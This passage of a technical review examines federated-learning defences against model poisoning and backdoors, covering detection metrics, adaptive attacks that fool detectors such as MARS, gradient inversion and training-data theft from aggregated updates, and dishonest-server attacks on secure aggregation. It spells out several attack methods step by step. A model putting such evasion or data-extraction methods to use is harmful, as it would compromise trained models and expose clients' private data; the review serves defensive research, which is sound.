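If a defence detects 80% of poisoning attempts, and each detection is independent of the others, an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, the defence would need to detect about 99% of attempts.

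Real attempts may not be independent. A defence that recognises a particular attack may catch it every time, so repeating it achieves nothing. But an attacker who can tell which attempts failed can improve the next one. Wan and colleagues describe an attack called 3DFed that does this with an indicator that shows whether the server accepted the poisoned updates.

Excluding clients once they are caught makes it harder for an attacker to keep trying. If eight hospitals expel a member the first time they catch it, a malicious hospital has only a 20% chance of getting any poisoned update through, because its first attempt has to succeed. Exclusion helps less against an attacker who controls ten phones, because each phone gets its own first attempt.

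### How a threshold trades misses against false alarms

Most defences calculate some measure of suspicion and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Möllering's thesis, for example, tests tolerance ranges such as three standard deviations from the values in recent rounds. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

For a simple illustration, suppose the suspicion scores of clean rounds follow a bell curve around 0, those of poisoned rounds follow one around 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If one round in 100 is poisoned, three possible thresholds give these results:

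| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Precision | Chance of catching all of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 6% | 79% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 27% | 18% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 79% | 0.1% |

None of these thresholds does well in both of the last two columns. Improving both would require a measure of suspicion that separates clean and poisoned rounds more widely. A paper that reports one pair of error rates gives only one row of such a table, and an operator with different priorities needs the other rows.

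The best threshold can also change during training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that a fixed threshold causes misses or false alarms when the number of active attackers varies from round to round. Some defences always divide the updates into two groups and discard the smaller one, so they throw away honest updates even when nobody is attacking.

EnCAgg groups updates that lie close together, and its threshold is the distance within which two updates count as neighbours. A threshold that is too low leaves honest updates outside the group, while one that is too high lets poisoned updates in. The server resets the threshold every round using the distances between a few clients it already knows to be honest. In tests, accuracy was stable when the threshold was between the 10th and 30th percentiles of those distances, but higher thresholds made the model worse under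 stealthy attacks. Those attacks were untargeted, so their effect was visible in the model's accuracy. An operator could not use accuracy to choose the threshold for a backdoor attack, because the effect would not be visible there.

### The trouble with adding the rates together

If the detection rate and one minus the false positive rate are added into a single score, two defences can have the same score but raise very different numbers of false alarms. The defence from the earlier example, with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 8%, scores 1.72, as does a defence with rates of 73% and 1%. Over 10,000 rounds with 100 attacks, the first catches seven more attacks than the second and raises 693 more false alarms.

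By scoring them equally, the sum treats one missed attack as being exactly as bad as 99 false alarms. The general calculation needs a cost for each miss, $c_m$, and for each false alarm, $c_f$:

$$\text{expected cost per round} = \pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,c_m + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\,c_f$$

The sum of the rates ranks defences correctly only if $\pi c_m = (1-\pi)c_f$. If half of all rounds are poisoned, a miss must be exactly as harmful as a false alarm, and if one round in 1,000 is poisoned, a miss must be 999 times as harmful. A missed backdoor in a diagnostic model may well be far worse than a lost round, but the operator should choose the ratio deliberately rather than accept the one implied by the sum.

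Wan and colleagues use a broader score, "comprehensive ability of defense". Their results match a plain average of four numbers: main task accuracy, 100 minus backdoor accuracy, the true positive rate, and 100 minus the false positive rate. On a dataset of handwritten digits, federated averaging with no defence scored 49.7 out of 100. It detected no malicious clients and backdoor accuracy was 99.7%, but it received 100 for never flagging an honest client and nearly 100 for main task accuracy.

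### When detection and backdoor accuracy disagree

An operator ultimately cares about what the model does, and the detection rate is a poor guide to that. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, report enough measures together to show why. They propose FedMAST, a defence that checks individual updates for several kinds of irregularity, and compare it with others on CIFAR-10. Their simulation has 100 clients, ten of them selected in each of 200 rounds. These are some of the results, with the two accuracies averaged over the last 100 rounds:

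| Attack | Defence | Poisoned updates accepted | Honest updates rejected | Backdoor accuracy | Main task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed trigger | FLAME | 15.8% | 18.1% | 89.5% | 85.1% |
| Distributed trigger | FedMAST | 0% | 4.2% | 0.9% | 94.4% |
| Layer-wise alignment | FLAME | 50.3% | 26.2% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| Layer-wise alignment | FedMAST | 7.7% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 95.8% |
| CovertLayers | FLAME | 40.6% | Not reported | 26.2% | 90.4% |

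In the distributed attack, each malicious client trains on a fragment of the trigger. Layer-wise alignment makes each layer of a poisoned update point in a similar direction to the same layer in honest updates. CovertLayers poisons only the layers that matter most for the backdoor and disguises the rest.

A higher detection rate against one attack doesn't mean a safer model, because attacks differ in strength. In the distributed attack, four of the ten clients in each round were malicious. FLAME rejected 84% of their poisoned updates, reducing their share of the accepted updates from 40% to about 11%, but the backdoor still worked about 90% of the time. Against CovertLayers, FLAME rejected only 59% of the poisoned updates, yet the backdoor worked 26% of the time.

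Missed updates can also be nearly harmless. FedMAST let through 7.7% of the poisoned updates in the alignment attack, and backdoor accuracy stayed at 1.6%. When Subramanian and colleagues removed its record of earlier rounds, it missed about a third of the poisoned updates and backdoor accuracy rose only to 5.7%. The effect was probably small partly because FedMAST replaces the average with the median of each parameter in rounds that look suspicious, which limits the effect of any missed update.

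In a more extreme example from *BackFed*, a distributed trigger on handwritten characters reached only 0.2% backdoor accuracy with no defence in place. The attack left the model harmless, so even a defence that caught every malicious update would have achieved almost nothing.

Even perfect detection of poisoned updates may not be enough against some triggers, because they exploit weaknesses that the clean model already has. *BackFed* includes attacks that optimise the trigger to fool the current global model. On CIFAR-10, such triggers reached a backdoor accuracy of up to 60% before the attacker had submitted any poisoned update.

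Backdoor accuracy also takes more than one number to describe. *BackFed* reports the average accuracy over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest accuracy, and the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds accuracy stays above 50% after the attack stops. Without a defence, a fixed-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 peaked at 71% and had a lifespan of 263 rounds. When the server took the median of the updates, the backdoor peaked at 91% but lasted only six rounds. The median therefore looks worse than no defence if the operator releases the model during the attack, but much better if training continues for a while afterwards.

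A low average backdoor accuracy can hide a serious failure. A defence called Robust Learning Rate had an average backdoor accuracy of 2.8% over those last 30 rounds against mislabelled rare images. But the highest value was 100% and the lifespan was 133 rounds, so the backdoor must have grown strong again after the attack stopped. Lifespan also depends on ordinary training settings. *BackFed* found that backdoors take hold and disappear faster when the server applies larger steps to the global model.

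### Honest clients with unusual data

False positives affect some clients more than others. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) criticises defences that exclude any client's model that deviates from the rest, because the finished model then works poorly for honest clients with unusual data.

FedMAST's wrongful rejections were concentrated in a few clients. Across the six main attacks, five clients submitted only 6.5% of the honest updates but accounted for 33% of all wrongful rejections. FedMAST rejected 69% of their updates, compared with just under 10% of those from the other honest clients. In a separate test with more uneven data, it rejected 83% of the updates from the five worst-affected clients. Main task accuracy fell by only half a percentage point between the start of the attack and the end of training.

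It isn't obvious what was unusual about these clients. In the test with more uneven data, the five had a fairly typical mix of labels. Their most common class made up 43% of their examples, compared with 46% across all clients. A server could not have predicted which clients FedMAST would shut out, even if it knew every client's label counts.

A defence can exclude some honest clients by design. One of FedMAST's rules flags clients whose suspicion score is above both the 85th percentile and a fixed minimum, so it can flag up to 15% of the clients with enough history even when all of them are honest. *GShield* learns what normal updates look like from the largest dense group of similar updates in early rounds, which are assumed to be free of attacks. It later filters out updates that don't fit, and this is meant to remove "low-quality" updates as well as malicious ones. A hospital that specialises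 in a rare disease might fall outside the group at the start, and the server would then compare all its later updates with a standard based on other hospitals.

Exclusion can harm clients as well as the model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to a client's reputation, exclusion from future projects and the loss of payments for taking part. It recommends that developers consider whether excluding a legitimate client does more harm than missing an attacker. The cost formula above can include such harms in $c_f$, but a single value doesn't show which clients bear them. An average false positive rate of 13.5% could mean that every client loses an occasional update, or that a few clients lose nearly all of theirs. Operators need the rate for each client, or at least for the worst-affected ones.

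### What an adaptive attacker does to a measured rate

A detection rate measures how well a defence performed against the attacks in a particular test. An attacker who knows the defence can look for an attack that the test didn't include.

Subramanian and colleagues designed the CovertLayers attack to evade FedMAST, but FedMAST still rejected every poisoned update. Their attacker knew how the defence worked but not its current thresholds or its records of past rounds. They did not test attackers who optimise directly against those records or who return under new identities.

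MARS fared worse when Wan and colleagues attacked it. MARS estimates how strongly each neuron can amplify a small change in its input, since a backdoor has to turn a small trigger into a large effect. It then divides the clients' models into two groups and discards the group with the higher estimates, or keeps both if they are similar enough. Against the ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, it had a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%.

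The adaptive attacker added a penalty to its training that pushed these values down. A weak penalty made no difference, but a stronger one brought the malicious models' values below those of the honest models, and MARS discarded the wrong group. Its true positive rate fell to 0% and its false positive rate rose to 97.5%. Backdoor accuracy was 100%, but main task accuracy was only 10%, which an operator would have noticed immediately. These figures suggest that the model gave every image the attacker's label.

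Wan and colleagues then changed the rule so that MARS kept the larger group, and it again caught every malicious model without rejecting any honest ones. But this version needs most clients to be honest. One advertised advantage of the original version was that it did not need an honest majority, and it had worked in a test where 95% of the clients were malicious.

Wan and colleagues also did not test any penalty strength between 0.01 and 0.05, a gap that an attacker might exploit. At 0.01 the malicious models' values were still high enough for the original MARS to catch them, and at 0.05 they were too low. Somewhere in between, the values may be so close to those of honest models that neither version can separate the two groups.

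## What counts as preserving privacy

FedMAST and MARS find poisoned updates by examining every client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Researchers use "privacy-preserving" for at least four different guarantees, so whether the term fits such a defence depends on which guarantee they mean.

### Four guarantees

| Guarantee | Who cannot learn what | Usual method | What stays exposed |
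|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data stays local | The server and the other clients never receive a client's examples | Training on the client's own machine | The update, to anyone who sees it |
| The server sees no single update | The server learns only the sum | Secure aggregation | The sum and every global model |
| Other clients see no single update | A client learns nothing about another's update beyond what the global model shows | Clients send updates only to the server, or into protected hardware | Every global model |
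| The final model reveals little about any one person | Someone who has the model can barely tell whether a given person's data helped to train it | Differential privacy | Individual updates, if the server adds the noise after collecting them |

A system can offer some of these protections without the others. In ordinary federated averaging, raw data stays local and clients see only global models, but the server reads every update. Google's new system does not keep data local and relies on encryption and protected hardware instead. *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) lists protection from the server and protection from other users as separate design goals. If only two hospitals take part, neither is protected from the other, because each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's.

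*FPLIER* (2026), which presents a federated method for extracting biological information, notes that differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the sum or the released model, while secure aggregation does not. A differential privacy guarantee also has to specify whom it covers. A phone usually holds one person's data, but a hospital holds thousands of patients' records, so protecting one patient is very different from protecting one client when the clients are hospitals.

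The released model can be a serious privacy risk by itself. In June 2026, Moritz Knolle and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published a study in *Nature* of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used in training. According to Zhao (2026), in *医疗AI模型存在隐私风险* ("Medical AI models carry privacy risks"), they used seven large clinical datasets, including medical images, electrocardiograms and health records, and could identify some individuals almost without error. People with rare diseases, ethnic minorities and poorer patients were at greater risk, and larger models leaked more. The study covered medical models in general, but keeping the data local would not protect against an attack on the finished model.

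### What a single update gives away

An update is computed from a client's data, and an attacker can try to run the computation backwards. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker starts with a guess at the data, calculates the update this guess would have produced, and keeps adjusting the guess until the two updates match. (A gradient lists how much each parameter should change to reduce the model's error on some examples.)

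Recovering a client's training data from its updates is harder with text than with images, because the attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a word outright. Recent attacks can still recover text, even from small updates. When clients adapt a language model together, they often train only a few small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA. *MineGrad* (2026) simulated 100 users who sent updates to these matrices to a server. The attack recovered four tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from each of the model's layers, so four layers were enough for a text of sixteen tokens.

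The most convincing demonstrations have recovered images, but many of them used simplified models or idealised training conditions. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested attacks by an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. They made the attack easier by using one image per update and giving the server the label. Of five modern image classifiers, only Swin-T allowed even a partial reconstruction, which showed rough shapes and colours. The attack recovered nothing recognisable from three object detectors under normal training. Small design choices mattered a great deal. The attack worked on one version of the ResNet18 network but failed on another that differed only in the order of operations inside each block.

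These results are reassuring for image models, within limits. Valadi and colleagues excluded text, servers that tamper with the model, and attackers who already know what the clients' data tends to look like. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning company. An attacker who can't reconstruct a patient's scan may still be able to tell whether that patient was in the data, which is easier.

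Regulators have had to make decisions on this sort of evidence. Two Swedish healthcare providers piloted federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information and that another participant could reconstruct it, though not easily. The project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided someone assesses the specific risks. The project used tables of patient data, so experiments on images and sentences are weak evidence of its actual risk.

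### Why a sum can leak too

It seems natural that adding many updates together would hide each one. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed in November that this isn't always enough. Their attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol and uses only the global models that every client receives. It compares the model before and after a round, $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$, to get the average gradient $G_t$, and then removes its own contribution:

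$$G_t = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta} \qquad\qquad R_t = \frac{c\,G_t - G_t^{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $c$ is the number of clients, and $R_t$ is the average gradient of all the others. Secure aggregation makes no difference to this calculation, since the attacker never needed an individual update. The attack then goes through four steps:

1. It finds the words. In many models it can read them off the rows of parameters that changed, as with a keyboard model's update. In one test this step found 866 of 921 tokens, with no wrong ones.
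2. It builds candidate sentences one token at a time. The gradient of the output layer contains traces of what came before each token, and the language model itself helps to judge which continuations are plausible.
3. It checks each candidate by calculating the gradient that the sentence would have produced and looking for it in the average.
4. It subtracts the gradients of all confirmed sentences and starts again, because what is left is easier to read.

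In a test with four other clients, each training on 32 short extracts from film reviews, the first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Repeated subtraction raised the total to 100, with no false recoveries. Earlier attacks had failed when the text contained more tokens than the model has dimensions for representing each one. In that range, the highest recovery rate was 80.2%.

The attack recovered just over 40% of the sentences when the sum covered 512 of them, and almost none when it covered many more. It would therefore probably fail against a keyboard model trained on thousands of phones per round, but it may work against a handful of hospitals training on small batches. With sequences of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences that the attack "confirmed" were wrong. The full method also works only on one family of language models. Clipping the gradients did not help defend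 against the attack, but adding random noise prevented exact recovery at every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried.

Summing clients' updates hides little when only one client contributes to part of the sum. If only one user in a round types the name of a rare disease, the change to that word's row comes entirely from that user. The server may not know which user it was, but the recovered text might identify them.

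Sums from different rounds can reveal more when the set of clients changes. In the earlier example, clients A, B and C had the private values 12, 30 and 7, which add up to 49. If the server also learned that A and B alone add up to 42, it could work out that C's value is 7. Real updates change from round to round, so this comparison is usually only approximate, but the risk remains. *FLiPD*, by Chandran, Önen and Schneider, explicitly guards against it, and *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that an observer can often link confidential information to a particular client without breaking the protocol. Hospitals that take part in most rounds but occasionally miss one are more exposed to this risk than phones that take part once.

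### A server that sends out different models

The protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017 can withstand a server that falsely reports which clients have dropped out. However, it protects only the clients' inputs, and the server influences those inputs because it supplies the model that clients train.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) turned this into an attack in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. The server sends the real model to one target and a sabotaged model to everyone else. The sabotaged model's parameters make every gradient zero, whatever data the client trains on. If C is the target, A and B submit 0 instead of 12 and 30. The masks cancel as they should, and the sum is C's value, 7. The attack works with any number of clients, even if the cryptography is perfect.

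Clients could notice that their updates were entirely zero and refuse to send them, so Pasquini and colleagues designed a less conspicuous version that controls only two parameters. The server prepares the target's model so that the gradients of these parameters are non-zero only if a particular picture is in the training batch, and it makes those gradients zero for all other clients. In tests on a small image classifier, this revealed with about 99% accuracy whether the picture was in the batch, for batches of up to 128 images.

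The main remedy is to make sure that all clients have received the same model. They can exchange signed fingerprints of it, which takes an extra round of messages. Pasquini and colleagues also propose deriving the masks partly from the model, which needs no extra round. If two clients have different models, their masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless total. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), clients compare authentication codes for the model they received and stop if any code differs.

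These fixes depend on clients having trustworthy copies of one another's public keys, because the server relays all their messages and could otherwise forge them. They also don't suit asynchronous federated learning, in which clients work on different versions of the model by design. Nor do they reveal when a server sends the same harmful model to every client, because the fingerprints match. *MedLeak* (2024) describes an earlier attack in which the server adds specially built modules to the front of the model and can calculate the clients' inputs from their updates. Clients who inspect the model may notice such a change.

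Differential privacy does not protect clients from a dishonest server if the server adds the noise, because it can leave the noise out. Noise added by the clients protects the content of an update, but the server can still link whatever information remains to the client it is targeting.

Adding a defence against poisoning can weaken these protections further. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) combines secure aggregation with a check on clients' updates and proves that this combination preserves privacy against an honest-but-curious server. The paper notes that some earlier protocols were said to withstand a malicious server, but that nobody had proved this for the versions that also check updates.

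### The argument that secure aggregation rules out detection

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that a server can't detect poisoned updates if it uses secure aggregation. Nguyen and Thai give the clearest account of the reasoning, which rests on four premises:

1. Detecting poison requires examining individual updates.
2. The server has to do the examining.
3. The server can examine an update only if it can read it.
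4. Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading any individual update.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The fourth describes what secure aggregation does, so a designer who wants to keep secure aggregation and still detect poisoning has to reject one of the other three.

| Reply | What it denies | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Test the combined model | That detection requires examining individual updates | Signs of the backdoor in the combined model, and enough honest testers |
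| Compute the check under encryption | That the server must be able to read what it examines | In two-server designs, servers that do not collude |
| Run the check in protected hardware | That the server's operator must be able to read what the server examines | Hardware that keeps its secrets |
| Have clients prove properties of their updates | That the server has to do the examining | A property that poisoned updates lack |

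Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) take the first approach in *BaFFLe*, using the same kind of testing by clients as Möllering's thesis. They accept that preventing malicious clients from submitting poisoned updates would require inspecting individual updates, so they aim only to detect that a round was poisoned. *FedGT* (2023) also tries to identify the malicious clients, by testing the summed updates of overlapping groups of clients.

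FLiPD computes the check under encryption. Each client splits its update into two shares that reveal nothing on their own and sends one to each of two servers. The servers together filter out unusual updates without learning which ones they removed, or how many. This protects privacy only if the two servers do not pool their shares, and an operator may struggle to find a second organisation that clients would trust to stay independent.

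With protected hardware, a program on the server can read the updates even though the server's operator cannot. CrowdGuard uses such hardware on clients' machines, so the server does not have to examine the updates itself.

Clients can run the check themselves and send the server a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update passed and reveals nothing else about it. Nguyen and Thai stress that the proof is not itself a defence, because its protection depends on the check. In Armadillo, clients prove that their updates are within a size limit. This would block the hundredfold enlargement used in model replacement, but a malicious client can still submit any update within the limit.

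*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) does not use secure aggregation. Each client keeps the part of the model that processes raw data and uploads the rest, along with a generator that imitates the output of the part it keeps. The server tests the uploaded parts on synthetic samples. This probably leaks less than a full update, but the server still receives each client's upload separately. A generator that imitates a client's data well must also contain some information about that data.

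### What the defence itself gives away

All of these defences produce results of their own, such as votes or lists of rejected updates, and these depend on clients' private data.

Even a yes-or-no vote can reveal information about a client's data. In BaFFLe, clients object if the new model's errors on some class have changed more than expected. Suppose a dishonest server damages the model's ability to recognise one rare tumour and sends it to all the hospitals. Those with enough pictures of that tumour will object, while those with none will notice nothing. The server learns which hospitals treat the disease, and it can do the same for another disease in the next round. Checking that all the hospitals received the same model doesn't prevent this, because the server sends the same damaged model to all of them.

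The server could also use secure aggregation for the votes, so that it learns only how many clients objected. This improves privacy, but a unanimous result still reveals every client's vote.

Detailed validation results reveal more about a client's data than votes do. If a hospital reports an error rate of 14.3% for some class, the model probably misclassified one of seven examples, or two of fourteen. For a rare disease, this nearly reveals the number of patients.

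Defences that group similar updates show the server which clients resemble one another. If hospital A is known for its burns unit and hospital B's updates are repeatedly grouped with A's, B probably treats burns too. FLiPD avoids this leak by hiding the filtering results even from the servers. But this also prevents anyone from investigating or expelling a client whose updates the filter keeps rejecting.

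Removing a suspect can expose its whole update. If the server has already seen the total of 49 and then asks for the same total without C, the difference is C's 7. The suspect must therefore be removed before anyone sees the first total, or the remaining clients must train again, which makes the comparison less exact. Testing overlapping groups carries a similar risk. Suppose the server learns these three sums:

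$$A+B=42 \qquad B+C=37 \qquad A+C=19$$

The group sums add up to 98, which is twice the total of the clients' values, so that total is 49 and C must be 7. The server can work out A and B in the same way. A scheme that uses group sums therefore has to choose its groups so that the server can't work out any single client's value.

Finally, naming a suspect reveals information about that client even if the accusation is false. Publishing FedMAST's list of suspects would have revealed to all the other clients that the few honest clients it kept rejecting had unusual data or training. Zero-knowledge proofs don't entirely prevent this. An honest hospital whose update exceeds the size limit must shrink it to produce a valid proof. If it doesn't, the server learns that the update was unusually large.

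## What makes a defence deployable

A defence that catches poisoned updates and keeps clients' data private can still be impractical, for example if it needs responses from phones that have gone offline. Whether an operator can run it depends on how much accuracy the model keeps, how much computing and network traffic the defence adds, how well it handles slow or missing clients, and whether it works with the operator's existing software. The defence's assumptions must also fit the deployment, since assumptions that hold for eight hospitals may not hold for a million phones.

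### How much accuracy an operator can spare

A loss of one percentage point in main task accuracy may outweigh the gain from retraining a model that already works well. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple retrained the model that picks an app when a user makes a request to the virtual assistant, such as to play music. The new model opened the right app without asking the user in 89.86% of cases, up from 89.18%. A defence that lowered this figure by one percentage point would have made the new model worse than the one it replaced.

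Rejecting updates can also reduce accuracy when the system adds noise for differential privacy, because fewer updates remain to offset the noise. In Apple's simulations, a model trained from scratch reached an accuracy of 85.2% with 10,000 devices per round and 83% with 1,000, against 85.6% when trained centrally. The noise probably explains only part of the gap between the two federated versions, since both ran for 500 rounds and the 1,000-device version trained on a tenth as much data. A defence that rejects many honest updates would both strengthen the effect of the noise and reduce the amount of training data.

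### Computing time and network traffic

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the processing power and memory of phones had become the main obstacle to training larger models at Google, with a practical limit of about 10 to 20 million parameters. A defence that makes phones test models or compute proofs uses the same scarce resources. Hospitals usually have more computing power to spare.

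The server's computing load depends on how the defence's work grows with the number of clients. FLiPD, the two-server defence of Chandran and colleagues, compares every pair of client updates, which means 28 comparisons for eight hospitals and about 21 million for 6,500 phones.

Traffic grows more slowly but can still be a problem. Suppose a defence works like Möllering's and sends each selected client the last ten global models along with the current one. If a model takes up 3.2 MB, each client has to download an extra 32 MB:

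| Clients per round | Ordinary traffic per round (one model down, one update up) | Extra traffic per round | Extra traffic over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 MB | 320 MB | 320 GB |
| 1,000 | 6.4 GB | 32 GB | 32 TB |

Total traffic is six times the ordinary amount in both cases. For a single client, the extra download takes about 26 seconds at 10 megabits per second, which seems tolerable. But Google's new system has trained models with up to 10 million parameters, and the largest would take up 40 MB at four bytes per parameter. Ten old copies would add 400 MB per phone, which would take more than five minutes to download at the same speed. Across 6,500 phones, the extra traffic would be 2.6 TB per round.

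Hospitals that take part in every round could avoid nearly all of this overhead by keeping the last ten models they received. A phone that takes part only once has no earlier models stored, so the overhead falls almost entirely on cross-device systems.

An operator may be able to send less than a whole model. In Apple's simulations, retraining only the top layer of the existing model worked better than retraining all of it. Successive global models would then differ only in that layer, so the server could send ten old top layers instead of ten old models.

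### Clients that are slow or disappear

Every extra message gives clients another chance to drop out. If each of ten phones has a 5% chance of dropping out before it replies, a defence that needs all ten replies will fail in about 40% of rounds. The defence therefore needs a rule for missing replies, and an attacker may be able to exploit that rule by not replying.

When Google trained its Japanese keyboard model on the old system, millions of phones never finished even ordinary training. Daly and colleagues found that interruptions rarely stopped an upload in the new system, where phones only prepare and upload their data.

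The old system also had to stop at several points in each round to wait for enough phones. Daly and colleagues (2024) report that phones kept waiting were more likely to drop out, and that a small change elsewhere could push a round below its minimum number of clients and make it fail. Engineers also found faults harder to trace, because rounds sometimes failed when nothing was wrong. A defence in which clients vote on each new model adds another waiting point. Such a defence would also be hard to test on half of the phones, because both halves would share the waiting points and affect each other's results.

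Slow devices are a related problem. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a benchmark in which an iPhone 16 Pro took 1.7 milliseconds to run a small vision model and a Samsung tablet took 3. If a round has a fixed deadline and the defence adds work, the slowest devices will miss the deadline first. The model would then learn less from people with older or cheaper phones, even though the defence never flagged their updates as suspicious.

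Meta avoids much of the waiting with an asynchronous system, which adds phones' updates as they arrive. Defences that compare all the updates from one round don't transfer easily to such a system, because phones may have computed their updates from different versions of the model.

### What a defence takes for granted

Many defences work only if something else is true of the clients or the server. Six common assumptions differ in how plausible they are for phones and for institutions:

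| Assumption | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| The server has clean test data | Plausible if the operator has its own data, but the data ages | Plausible if members may share a small sample |
| Most clients are honest | Plausible if fake phones can't join | Plausible in a group of eight, fragile in a group of two or three |
| Two servers do not collude | Possible with an outside partner | Plausible if independent institutions run them |
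| Every client has protected hardware | Implausible | Plausible, at a price |
| The first rounds are free of attacks | Hard to ensure if anyone can join | Plausible after a supervised pilot |
| Honest clients have similar data | Implausible | Usually implausible |

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defences partly by what the server has to know. One defence, FLTrust, needs clean data at the server, which computes its own update on a small dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates resemble it more closely. Apple could probably have supplied such data, since it had about 788,000 examples for its simulations. But Apple's old model, trained on older server data, no longer matched what users did, and a test set of the same age would have the same problem. Hospitals could each contribute a few cases if the law allows it, though a small shared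 sample would be a poor standard for judging updates from a hospital with unusual patients.

An honest majority in the whole population doesn't guarantee one in every round. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random each round, malicious clients will be the majority in about 0.6% of rounds. With 6,500 clients per round, this would practically never happen. Taking over a fifth of all phones would be very expensive, but an attacker may be able to imitate many phones cheaply. In 2024, Daly and colleagues still listed mutual proof of identity between clients and servers as a goal for future systems. A hospital consortium knows who its members are, but if it has only three, two compromised hospitals are a majority.

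Chandran and colleagues rely on two servers run by independent organisations that have legal, contractual or reputational reasons not to collude. This arrangement has some precedent for phones, as Daly and colleagues' 2024 paper cites an Apple design with non-colluding servers. In a consortium, a university and a hospital could run one server each. FLiPD's privacy guarantee holds even if one server colludes with some of the clients, provided that the other server and at least one client are honest. This matters when an organisation that runs a server also takes part in the training.

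Protected hardware on every client is realistic only where the operator can demand it. Intel's OpenFL can run training inside protected hardware at each site, so the server can check which code produced an update before accepting it. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a similar arrangement in which client sites run only training code approved in advance. A hospital can buy suitable machines, but a keyboard developer can't choose the hardware in millions of people's phones. Google instead put the protected hardware in its own data centres, although Daly and colleagues note that current versions of such hardware have known security limitations.

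Clean early rounds are easiest to arrange among institutions, which can begin with a pilot on checked data. But a malicious member could be present from the start and behave well until the pilot ends. In a federation of phones, the operator could start with staff devices, but their data might give the defence a misleading baseline for normal updates.

The last assumption fails in both settings. Apple's simulations gave each device one example on average, so two honest updates could differ as much as two people's requests to the assistant. Each hospital holds far more data, but Chen and colleagues point out that patients with different diseases tend to go to different hospitals, and that large hospitals often have more and better data.

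Most of the defences in Khan and colleagues' classification run on the server before it combines the updates. Many of these also assume that the server can read each update, which secure aggregation prevents.

### What the platforms ship

Few operators write a federated-learning system from scratch, so it matters which defences existing platforms include. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities, and find no security guarantee against poisoning in 11 of them. The other three, IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower, all include Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours. By contrast, all 14 platforms offer at least one privacy technique.

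"Guarantee" is too strong a word for Krum, because its close relative Multi-Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates in one of the tests described earlier. Six of the 14 entries on the list are only simulators, where a missing defence harms nobody directly. Of the eight that support real deployments, six have no guarantee.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to defences that are complicated to implement, need a lot of computation or require extra infrastructure. These reasons are plausible, but a list of features can't confirm them. Developers may also have left defences out because customers asked for privacy and didn't mention poisoning.

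The platforms' own documentation is more encouraging. FedML, one of the 11, lists at least 11 defences, including Krum, the median and limits on the size of updates. *FedMLSecurity* describes the component that contains them as a benchmark for simulating attacks and defences, which may be why Chen and colleagues did not count it. An engineer could still use it as a starting point.

TensorFlow Federated, from Google, is another of the 11. It includes a "robust aggregator" that replaces extremely large values with zero and shrinks updates above a certain size. The documentation says this is meant to handle corrupted data and outliers, but it should also limit the hundredfold enlargement of updates used in model replacement. The *secure aggregator* combines the same steps with secure aggregation, but the client's software has to do the shrinking, so an attacker who has modified the software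 can skip it.

This also affects Chen and colleagues' argument that attackers can't rely on secure aggregation to hide enlarged updates because more than half of the industrial platforms lack it. Their table credits four of the nine platforms with secure aggregation, not counting TensorFlow Federated. Including TensorFlow Federated makes five, a small majority.

A platform's feature list can include defences that do not work together. Flower's *strategy* documentation includes Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean, and the platform also offers secure aggregation, according to Flower's *Secure Aggregation Protocols*. But Krum has to compare the individual updates that secure aggregation hides, so an operator cannot use both in the same training run without a version of Krum that works on hidden updates.

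NVIDIA's FLARE, which is not on Chen and colleagues' list, is aimed at institutions such as hospitals and banks. NVIDIA names model poisoning and backdoors among the main security concerns. It lists six areas of protection, including identity checks, audit logs and protected hardware, but none of them tests whether an update is poisoned. One checks the code of a training job for unsafe components before the job runs. Identity checks and logs still help in a consortium because they make it harder for a member to deny having sent a particular update.

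### Adding a defence to a running system

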